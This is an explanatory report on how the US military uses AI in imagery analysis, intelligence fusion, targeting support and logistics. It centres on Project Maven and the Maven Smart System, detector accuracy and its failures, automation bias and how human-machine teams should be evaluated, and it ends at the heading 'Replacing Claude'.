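# How the US military uses AI in intelligence, targeting and logistics, and how well people perform with it

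## What is military AI used for, and what is a human in the loop?

The US military uses artificial intelligence (AI) mostly to sort information and suggest actions based on it. Software marks vehicles in drone video, combines reports from many sensors on one map, ranks weapons for a strike, helps plan supply and estimates when an aircraft part will fail. In nearly all these uses, a person reviews the output or makes the decision, at least officially. The Pentagon's best-known AI programme, Project Maven, began in 2017 with computer vision, which is AI that locates and labels objects in images and video. Large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots, came later, and military staff now use them to query databases, summarise documents and draft plans.

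### Five uses

Drones and satellites produce far more images than analysts can look at. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite firm, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In image and video analysis, AI goes through the images first. A typical task is to draw a yellow box around each possible target in a live drone feed so that an analyst can confirm or reject the label.

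Intelligence fusion means combining reports from different sensors and sources into one account of what is where. A fusion system might put a radar track, an intercepted signal and a drone picture of the same valley on one map. Analysts used to do this by hand, sometimes from printouts collected from separate terminals. Targeting support begins once a target is on the map. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the software compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and a user chooses among them.

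Logistics, the supply and movement of forces, has come later to these platforms. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that the 2026 war with Iran had shown the Pentagon it needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions stocks (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). Predictive maintenance, the fifth use, means servicing a part because data suggest that it will soon fail. One task is to estimate how many hours an aircraft component has left. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, 2024), a study from the research institute RAND, advised the Air Force to limit AI to that kind of failure analysis when it stocks spare parts. It advised against using AI to decide which depot sends which parts to which base, because failure records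 are split among so many places that an algorithm would have too few examples to learn from.

Use of the Pentagon's AI platforms has grown quickly. The Maven Smart System (MSS), built by the software company Palantir, joins data feeds, AI detections and targeting steps on one map. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026. By September it had more than 100,000, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, whose remarks were reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial LLMs, opened in December 2025 and has far more users. Mazol said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one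 week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official. The number of users in one week should not exceed the total number of users, so the officials were probably using counts with different dates or definitions. Much of what people do on GenAI.mil is office work, such as writing job descriptions, so we can learn little about AI in combat from its user numbers.

### Software that advises and weapons that fire

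All five uses normally rely on decision support systems, which are software that finds, ranks or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the two across the targeting cycle. It divides the cycle into setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the attack, and assessing its effects. Autonomous weapons operate only during the attack, while support software can be used at any stage, although its use in setting the overall goals is probably still more an aspiration than a practice.

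An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher will attack the bus unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a support system hurts people only if someone believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the safety of support software depends on whether its users can challenge, correct or disregard what it shows them. They add that such software influences decisions well before anyone fires, since a ranked list of targets draws attention to those at the top.

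Some equipment fits both descriptions, depending on its mode. The Patriot air defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages by itself. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any of the most capable general-purpose models inside autonomous weapons, according to *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Congressional Research Service briefing.

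### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the path from a detection to an action. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a human supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without further intervention once someone switches it on.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applies these terms more narrowly, to the selection of targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a guided missile that finds its own way to a target counts as having a human "in the loop" if an operator selected the target. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, such as a programme that only proposes targets to an officer.

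"In the loop" also covers several different jobs. Suppose a drone films a truck under some trees, and the software draws a box around it and labels it "missile launcher".

- An analyst who labels the truck decides what the picture shows without help, and engineers may later use that label to train the software.
- An analyst who checks the detection starts from the machine's answer and looks for evidence against it, perhaps in yesterday's footage of the same road.
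- A targeting officer who chooses takes the identification as settled and weighs this launcher against other targets, and one weapon against another.
- A commander who approves gives permission for the strike, and for that needs to know who lives nearby, what the law and the orders allow, and how sure the analyst was.

If the commander sees only the box and a button, and no analyst has gone back to the video, then nobody has checked whether the truck is a launcher, even though a human was in the loop.

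The Military Times opinion article *The military’s fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) calls bare approval of this kind a design failure. It argues that attention drifts in a job that consists mostly of waiting, and that skills fade until the operator can no longer supervise the machine. Its example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, so evidence about targeting staff is still needed to tell whether the same happens to them. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, also worries that the phrase "human in the loop" gives false security. However, she recommends better training, testing and procedure, and sees no general need for a person to control every step.

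### Precision, recall and automation bias

Two numbers describe how well a system detects things. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects, or real faults, that it finds. Suppose 10,000 vehicles use the road under the drone and 10 of them are missile launchers. The software flags 9 of the launchers and 1 in every 100 ordinary vehicles, which makes about 100 false alerts. Its recall is 9 out of 10, or 90 percent, and its precision is 9 out of 109, or about 8 percent. Precision is this low, even though the software classifies 99 percent of the vehicles correctly, because launchers are so rare.

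Engineers can make the software stricter, which usually reduces false alerts but misses more launchers. Which setting is better depends on what people do with the alerts. Analysts may find a launcher that the software missed if they still watch the rest of the video, but not if they watch only the flagged clips. RAND's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* uses a simple mathematical model of software that steers analysts towards useful information. In the model, the software's value depends on how analysts use it as well as on its error rates.

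Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. Low recall creates more opportunities for errors of omission, and low precision for errors of commission. The bias also occurs without AI. In Britain, a faulty accounting system at the Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, because people were more willing to believe in hundreds of thefts than in a software fault. People can also distrust a machine that is right, and Kahn and colleagues classify one case involving a Navy air defence system as this kind of mistake. Training, screen design and an organisation's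 rules all affect whether people trust a machine too much or too little.

### Output, accuracy and consequences

Most public claims about military AI concern output, meaning how much work gets done and how fast. The United States used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS put at ten times what was possible before the system. Stanley put the campaign's total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. Neither number measures accuracy (how many of those targets were what the targeting file described) or consequences (whether the strikes achieved their purpose and whom they killed). CSIS also wrote that MSS can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this claim on users' ability to validate AI labels on the screen, and gives no error rate.

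| Use | Output | Accuracy | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and video analysis | Hours of video searched | Precision and recall of detections | Threats found in time, or missed |
| Intelligence fusion | Time to a finished picture | Reports matched to the right object | Decisions that rested on a true picture |
| Targeting support | Targets proposed or struck | Targets that were what the file described | Missions achieved, wrongful deaths |
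| Logistics | Plans drafted per day | Gap between forecast and real demand | Units supplied on time |
| Predictive maintenance | Parts flagged | Flagged parts that were really failing | Aircraft available to fly |

Gains in one column may not carry over to the next. Correctly predicting that a pump will fail doesn't keep an aircraft flying if the depot has no replacement. Errors may not carry over either. A false detection that an analyst catches takes a few minutes of the analyst's time and harms nobody. High output can also create a new problem. Harper reported that after citing the figure of 13,000 targets, Stanley asked whether American supply chains could support that pace for months or years.

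An AI system that is accurate in one setting may not be accurate in another. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that combat data are scarce and that deception and sensor placement can skew them. A detector that did well in an exercise in North Carolina might do much worse against an enemy who hides launchers under nets.

### A person, a machine, or both

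To find out whether AI helps, testers have to compare a person alone, the machine alone, and the two together on the same task. If analysts alone identify 80 of 100 vehicles correctly, the software alone 90, and analysts with the software 86, then the software improves the analysts' results, which is a reason to adopt it. But the team does worse than the software alone, so the analysts must be overruling right answers more often than they correct wrong ones. Testers who compared only analysts with and without the software would see the improvement but miss this problem. If the team had scored 95, the analysts would have been adding something the software lacked.

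The Navy tells F/A-18 fighter pilots to keep both hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn uses this example to show that a person can remain responsible, and keep watching, without controlling the machine.

Average scores are not enough to judge a team's targeting, though, because some errors matter more than others. A reviewer who wrongly rejects several real launchers but stops one attack on a hospital has lowered the team's score and probably improved the result of the operation. A useful trial would count each type of error separately and also look at the cases in which the machine was wrong.

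Public claims seldom come from such trials. The best-known productivity figure for MSS is that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. The smaller group was taking part in exercises in 2023 and 2024, not fighting a war, and had newer sensors and communications than the cell in Iraq two decades earlier. The comparison suggests a large saving in labour, but it cannot isolate AI's contribution. The natural way to measure that would be to run a second cell without the software at the same exercise.

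### Who publishes the evidence

The services hold the best data and also want money for the systems. At the conference where Mazol gave his user figures, he named funding for new government data centres as one of the department's main requests to Congress. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for MSS and a companion system. Official claims about speed deserve attention, but they tend not to explain how the speed was measured. For example, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself, wrote that GenAI.mil had cut many tasks "from months to days" but did not show its method.

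Vendors know their products well but have contracts to protect. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract above $1 billion in 2025, and CSIS drew part of its account of MSS from unpublished Palantir documents. Journalists reach people whom the Pentagon would not choose to speak publicly, but their reporting can include claims that outsiders cannot test. For example, an anonymous official told the reporter Katrina Manson, for her book *Project Maven*, that LLMs make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Academics publish their methods and can run all three comparisons, though usually with volunteers and unclassified stand-ins for the real software. Think tanks also have sponsors, and three European foreign ministries paid for Blanchard and Bruun's work.

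Auditors have legal access to the records and nothing to sell, so their findings are the most useful and the greatest loss when kept secret. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a memo dated 29 June, lists five earlier evaluations whose recommendations the office will follow up. The two that deal with AI in intelligence work are both classified. One, from 2023, examined language technology at the defence intelligence agencies. The other, dated 10 February 2026, examined how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, had integrated Maven. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* noted that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or internal quality assessments even for GenAI.mil's unclassified office work.

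## How well does AI find objects in images and video?

Computer vision can search far more imagery than people can, but it misses and mislabels many objects, especially in places that look different from those in its training images. The few published accuracy figures for Project Maven are at least two years old, so they are more useful for understanding the software's errors than for judging its current accuracy.

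### How Project Maven began

By 2017 American drones were recording more video than the military's analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, proposed that AI should go through the video first. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked for a demonstration, and a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model only put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, but Work was satisfied and approved Project Maven in April 2017, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project.

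Officials presented Maven as an aid to intelligence analysts. Manson told The Wire China that for several years people avoided the word "targeting" even in internal discussions, although some of the founders had always had targeting in mind.

Google was an early contractor. Pigman (2026) reports in *AI at war* that more than 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against the work in 2018, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Google supported its algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. A small firm then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought the firm and stopped the work.

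Cukor had also wanted Google to build a digital map that gave a detection's coordinates when users clicked on it. He turned to Palantir, whose data software he had helped bring to Afghanistan in 2011, and its prototype became the Maven Smart System. Manson says companies such as Amazon and Microsoft produced the AI, so a map that runs smoothly is no evidence that the detections on it are right.

### From labelled pictures to an alert

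To build a detector for missile launchers, people first collect images and draw a box around every launcher in them. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book. People also need to collect "negative examples", which are pictures without a launcher. Ideally, some of these show things that resemble one, such as fuel tankers. A detector trained without pictures of fuel tankers may flag every long truck. Pierson (2026) writes in *Sensing the Threat* that negative examples often matter as much as positive ones. Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which now runs Maven's image detection.

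Good labels have been hard to get. The Maven team first used volunteers from the military services, but their work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried several companies, with mixed results. NGA later planned a labelling effort worth more than $700 million. Two years earlier, the world had spent an estimated $800 million on labelling, according to a news item on NGA's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* (GEOINT is geospatial intelligence, which comes from images and maps).

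Engineers use the labelled images to train the detector, a neural network. The network is a large set of adjustable numbers that converts an image's pixels into boxes and labels. A program repeatedly compares the network's boxes with the ones people drew and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. The engineers then test the detector on labelled images they kept out of training, usually counting a box as correct if it has the right label and overlaps enough with the box a person drew. The test score therefore depends on the quality of the labels, and it applies only to images like those in the test.

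The trained detector then runs on new imagery, a step called inference, and gives each box a label and a confidence score, such as "launcher, 0.85". If the scores are well calibrated, about 85 of every 100 boxes with that label and score will contain a launcher. Calibration can fail because the network computes the score only from patterns it learned from its training images. Someone also has to set a threshold, such as 0.7, and the system hides every box that scores lower.

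The remaining boxes go to an analyst, who looks at the image, and perhaps at older images of the same place, and confirms or rejects each label. Engineers can add these decisions to the training images and retrain the detector, which improves the next version. But if the analyst confirms a false box, the mistake goes into the training data. And if the detector misses a launcher, the analyst has no box to correct, so the engineers will not learn of the miss unless someone also searches the imagery that the software did not flag.

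### Why rare targets need review

Suppose the detector examines 10,000 objects, 100 of which are launchers. It finds 90 of the launchers but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900 objects, which makes 198 false alerts. The analyst receives 288 alerts, and 90 of them are correct, so the precision is about 31 percent.

The detector is still useful because it saves the analyst time. At one minute per object, checking the alerts takes just under five hours, while checking all 10,000 objects would take about 167 hours. The analyst can discard the false alerts they recognise, but won't find the 10 launchers the detector missed by checking only the alerts.

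Small changes in conditions make a large difference. In a hypothetical example, a stricter threshold reduces the launchers found to 70 and the false alerts to 50, snow reduces the launchers found to 30, and the detector flags 90 of 100 decoys an enemy has added.

| Situation | Launchers found | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 of 100 | 198 | 31% |
| Only 10 of the 10,000 objects are launchers | 9 of 10 | 200 | 4% |
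| Stricter threshold | 70 of 100 | 50 | 58% |
| Snow | 30 of 100 | 198 | 13% |
| 100 decoys added | 90 of 100 | 288 | 24% |

The stricter threshold nearly doubles the precision but misses 20 more launchers. With only 10 launchers to find, about one in 23 of the same detector's alerts is correct. Real searches probably resemble the second row more closely, since most vehicles in a satellite image of a whole province are ordinary cars and trucks.

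*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 false detections, which would be too many for a commander to act on directly and a heavy load even for a team of analysts.

### Published accuracy figures

The first field trial took place in December 2017 at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, using video from a small ScanEagle drone. A few days into the trial, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time. After little more than a week and several software updates, it was correct about 80 percent of the time, according to an account carried by UAS Vision.

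Manson's book reports much worse performance in the same period. The special operations troops given Maven's software in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. Kraus writes that they later got some value from it with a contractor's help, but that more than half of its detections were wrong. The software labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the next year it labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. The two accounts may concern different places and versions of the software. The higher figures also deserve more caution because they appeared within weeks of the trial, when the team was planning to expand the project.

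The software also detected people whom humans had missed or were slow to notice. During a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. In another case, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst spotted a shepherd walking into view. The analyst took 40 seconds to notice the man, but when the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. These cases are good reasons to give analysts a detector, especially one that looks for civilians. However, they are isolated cases that people remembered because they were striking, and we do not know how many rocks and trees the same software flagged on those days.

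In the best-known comparison, from 2024, analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a Bloomberg report by Manson. The analysts' figure is useful in itself because the Maven team had long struggled to test its algorithms without a baseline for human performance. It also shows that people working without the software make many errors.

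The comparison covers analysts alone and the software alone, but not analysts using the software, which is how the military means to work. Also, "identified correctly" could mean either the share of objects found or the share of labels that were right, so we cannot work out the number of false alerts from it. The Maven team objected to such comparisons because an algorithm can search areas so large that no analyst would ever have looked at them. This is a fair point. If nobody would otherwise look, a detector that finds 60 percent of the objects is a big improvement, as long as someone checks what it finds.

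### Jungle, snow, new angles and decoys

A detector trained on pictures of launchers can learn the background along with the launchers. Maven's early video came mostly from the dry landscapes where American drones were flying. Models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had a rate of only 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

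The same thing happened in Ukraine in 2022, when the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so the military could not use them to check whether a strike had worked. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. American officers then gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asked Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers to retrain their algorithms overnight. The military kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for use in Ukraine. Scores began to recover, but Manson told The Wire China that this took time, and that the opening days of a war are when a military most needs detectors suited to the terrain.

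An AI program's accuracy can fall sharply when the camera angle changes. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test of an experimental target recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described in December 2021. The program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was correct about 25 percent of the time, although its own estimate was 90 percent.

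For users, the false confidence is worse than the low accuracy. An analyst who knows that a detector does badly in a new place can check everything or switch it off. But if every box shows 0.9, a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8 removes none of the errors, and the screen looks the same as when the detector is working well. Simpson blamed the training data and still wanted the Air Force to pursue AI for detection. The program was experimental, and the 25 percent figure does not measure Maven's performance. Still, the test is a strong reason to try a detector on labelled images from each new sensor and region before relying on its confidence scores.

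Collecting those images is difficult. A driverless car company can film more streets, but the US military cannot photograph Russian or Chinese missile launchers from every angle and in all weathers. So researchers also use synthetic training data, which consists of artificial images generated from real ones.

In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. According to Manson, accuracy at sea still falls short of what anyone would want. Some boats carry only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking. She also reports that attempts to run target recognition on board drones have not yet succeeded, partly because the software is difficult to fit to many different types of drone.

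Enemies deliberately make detection harder. Camouflage makes a detector miss more targets, and decoys make it raise more false alerts. A dummy launcher made of wood or inflated rubber may get a high confidence score because it was built to look like the objects in the training pictures. A Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". An analyst is more likely to recognise a decoy with other evidence, such as an infrared image that shows no engine heat, or older pictures showing that the "launcher" has not moved for weeks.

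Much analysis only requires knowing that an object is a tank. Pierson notes that targeting may require analysts to distinguish a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian tank types, because the difference can have legal and military consequences. Detectors need detailed labels to make this distinction, and those labels go out of date when the enemy modifies its equipment. Secrecy rules often prevent developers from seeing the images they need to retrain the detectors.

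### NGA's detectors and machine-made reports

NGA took over Maven's work on imagery in December 2022, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office took the rest, according to the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). In November 2023 NGA's part became a programme of record, meaning it has its own place in the defence budget. Outside companies still do much of the development. Brett Markham, NGA's deputy director, told an industry conference in May 2026 that the agency "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build the most advanced AI models from scratch, quoted in SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026).

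NGA's analysts use the detections to decide which images to examine first. The need for this triage will grow, because the agency expects the volume of data it takes in to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, according to Bredenkamp (2026), in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*. The agency also uses detectors for both warning and targeting. For warning, it looks for changes from what is normal in a place, such as new vehicles at a base. For targeting, it has to tell combatants from non-combatants, as its former director Frank Whitworth explained in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*. A false alert in warning usually wastes some of an analyst's time, but in targeting it can lead to an attack on the wrong people, so a detector that is good enough for warning may not be good enough for targeting.

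The agency's recent figures measure speed and volume, but not how many detections were correct. Markham (2026), in *National Security Space Programs*, told Congress that NGA Maven had over 30,000 active users and produced millions of detections. Military commands had reported that it cut the time needed to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 percent in some cases, and automated tools did about 30 percent of basic analytic work. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reported that computer vision helped analysts sort through 40 percent more imagery in an earlier year. These gains are probably real, although the 80 percent is the best result, not the typical one.

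Some of NGA's reports now reach readers without any analyst working on them. In June 2025 Whitworth, then the agency's director, announced a standard label reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (Breaking Defense, *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says*). A table on the label shows whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the product. Whitworth said that commanders, the defense secretary and the president needed this information to judge the risk and ask questions.

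A label helps, but it leaves the checking to the reader. When a machine does both the analysis and the distribution, no human reviews the report before it goes out. The first person who could notice a mistake may be a commander with little time, no training in reading satellite images and perhaps no access to the original picture. Whitworth accepted that a human may need to double-check the machine's work in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. His successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said in May 2026 that humans remain in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). Both statements leave open who decides which products need a check.

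NGA has tried to make detector testing more uniform. In 2024 it announced a pilot programme to accredit computer vision models, aiming to set a government standard for their robustness and reliability, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). A further accreditation campaign ran until 21 July 2026. No scores from either appear to be public.

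The NGA page on AI says Maven has helped military commands by, among other things, improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The page gives no numbers or test conditions, and it is unclear whether the models have reached that level or are only approaching it. In February 2026, inspectors who examined NGA's use of Maven found "significant progress", but also that the agency had no formal process for setting priorities and standards for Maven's current and future AI capabilities. The public summary of their classified report contains no accuracy figure.

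The latest public accuracy figure for Maven appears to be Bloomberg's from 2024. Today's detectors are probably better, since general-purpose vision models have improved a great deal. In *Vision Evals* (2026), a test by the software vendor Roboflow that does not use military imagery, the best model averaged 89.4 percent over five tasks, including counting objects and reading text. According to Pierson, large pretrained models also need fewer hand-labelled images and adapt more easily to new sensors and places. But a model with a high average on ordinary pictures could still score very low on camouflaged launchers in snow.

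Pierson considers the technology mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption. She wants machines to do the first search by default, and analysts to scan images by hand only where they can justify it. Her argument from volume is strong, since people cannot look at all the imagery. But she gives no detection rates to show that the technology is mature, and her own account of camouflage and outdated training data suggests that part of the problem is still technical. Her proposal seems reasonable for regions where NGA has recent labelled images and retrains often, but risky for the first week of a war somewhere new. NGA could measure this risk by having analysts search a random sample of the images in which the software found nothing and count what it missed.

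## How does AI combine intelligence from many sources?

Fusion software saves analysts much of the time they once spent collecting reports from separate systems, and it can get a warning to a pilot within seconds. Officials have said far more about the software's speed than about how often the combined picture is accurate. A fused map can look more certain than the reports behind it, because a symbol may come from an old record or from one report that arrived twice.

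### One truck and three sensors

Suppose a truck is driving north through a valley in Iran. An aircraft's radar, a radio listening station and a drone all detect it within three minutes.

| Source | Time | Position | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 10:00 | Within 200 metres | Truck-sized object moving north at 40 km/h |
| Radio intercept | 10:02 | Somewhere in an area 5 km long | Signal of a type that missile units use |
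| Drone video | 10:03 | Within 20 metres | Long truck with a covered load |

Identifying a missile launcher takes more than one report. The radar can't distinguish a launcher from a fuel tanker, the intercept doesn't show which vehicle was transmitting, and the drone's camera can't show what is under the cover. Together, the three reports make it fairly likely that the truck is a launcher, provided they all concern the same truck.

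The software first converts the reports into one format. This takes work because, as CSIS notes, many sensors came with custom data formats that are not easily compatible. Reports may also give positions on different grids and times in different time zones. Iran is three and a half hours ahead of Greenwich, so if the software reads local time as Greenwich time, it may show one truck as two.

Next, the software works out which reports concern the same object. At 40 kilometres an hour, the truck should be 2 kilometres further north when the drone films it. It may have slowed down or turned, so the software allows for an error of perhaps 300 metres. A truck filmed 150 metres from the expected point is probably the same one, while a truck 1,500 metres away is probably another. The intercept is harder to match, since an area 5 kilometres long may contain half a dozen vehicles.

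The software then puts a single symbol on the map, with the time and source of each report. A standard way to combine positions is to weight each by the inverse square of its typical error. The drone's estimate, with an error of 20 metres, therefore counts 225 times as much as the radar's, with an error of 300 metres.

When new reports arrive, the software moves the symbol or changes its label. If none arrive, it should show that the position is becoming less certain, because after ten minutes the truck could be nearly 7 kilometres away. If the drone returns and films the truck with its cover off, revealing a fuel tanker, the label has to change on the map and in every system that copied it.

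AI is most useful for turning pictures, speech and text into reports that software can match. The matching doesn't necessarily need AI, because radar engineers have used statistical methods for it for decades. CSIS describes what the Maven Smart System takes in and displays, but not how it matches reports, so it is unclear how much of the matching AI does.

A wrong match is hard to notice. If the radio was in a command car behind the truck, the software has attached a missile unit's signal to what may be a fuel tanker, and the analyst sees a "launcher" supported by three sources. An analyst who can open the original reports might see that the intercept fits several other vehicles equally well.

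### What MSS brings together

Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected its version of the Maven Smart System (MSS) to 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that the number has since grown significantly. The feeds include detections from drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and supply data, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. The Defense Department owns the data, and a contractor operates the software.

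Users share a live map where they can switch between sensors and see friendly forces and civilian populations. Palantir also lists planning, managing targets and sharing intelligence with allies as basic capabilities of the system. People can approve and order strikes from the same screen.

Stanley said in March 2026 that before MSS, moving from a detection to a strike took "about eight or nine systems", with people carrying detections from one to another. In September, according to Defense One, he said MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. These numbers are rough, but the change is easy to believe. People can get a digit wrong each time they retype a coordinate, so fewer systems should also mean fewer copying errors.

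Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that would leave 18 minutes for analysis. If the software halved the gathering time, an analyst would have more than five hours. Cukor's figures are an estimate, and he started the project. The benefit also depends on whether commanders use the extra time to have analysts check each target more carefully or process many more targets.

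The number of MSS users doubled between January and September 2026. Mazol linked this growth to the war with Iran, but the war may not have sped it up at all. Palantir said that the number of users had already been doubling every six months for more than two years. Starting from the 20,000 users reported in May 2025, that rate would give about 50,000 in January 2026 and 127,000 in September, which is more than double.

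The number of users will probably keep rising, partly because the services are handing out accounts. Since 1 October 2026, the Marine Corps has told units at every level to give accounts to authorised personnel. A source told Vincent that this would give the Corps access to MSS at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels. The user count does not measure how many people open the system every day or whether it helps them.

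MSS is also gaining new uses, which Stanley said include budgeting, force readiness and simulation (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Marines have added an AI tool for operational reports, which officials said would help a service that was "data-rich but information-poor" (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to take over all oversight of MSS. That office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America.

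The need for secure computing may limit this expansion. Harper reported that Mazol told the conference the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data, so it has asked Congress to fund its own data centres. It also wants computers in containers that it can place near the fighting.

### Asking the map a question

LLMs let people search all this data without writing code. An analyst might ask, "Which trucks left this base since Monday and passed within 5 kilometres of a known launch site?" Typically, the LLM turns the question into a database search, other software runs the search, and the LLM writes up the result. If the LLM puts the wrong dates in the search, the answer will still read smoothly, so the analyst needs to see the search and the records it returned.

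Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS describe several LLM tools in MSS. Maven Threads works with documents that users upload, for example by summarising a stack of reports. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to the information and tools of the user's organisation. Maven Logic lets people who cannot program build and test their own LLM functions.

LLMs can also look for patterns across thousands of computer vision detections, according to Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA. An LLM might find that trucks visit the same warehouse every Tuesday night, which one analyst watching one video would probably miss. But false detections can also form patterns. If a detector mistakes the same rock for a vehicle whenever the morning shadows are long, the LLM may report a vehicle that arrives at dawn and leaves by noon. The analyst should look at some of the original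 images before relying on the pattern.

MSS also helps with foreign disclosure, the process of deciding which intelligence the United States may give to an ally. It includes a library of disclosure rules that staff can search with an LLM. It also tracks requests and automatically sends partner networks the products that staff may release. CSIS calls the disclosure process notoriously slow, and these tools could shorten the wait for allies. A mistake could expose a secret source or keep an ally from getting a warning it needed.

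Public demonstrations are weaker evidence of what MSS can do. In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst asks an AI assistant about the battlefield and it proposes plans, but the video showed features the company was still planning. A Palantir blog post from March 2026 described assistants that answer questions about detections from other companies' AI. If an assistant receives only the detections and not the images, it can't tell when the other AI has mistaken a tree for a launcher.

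### Replacing Claude

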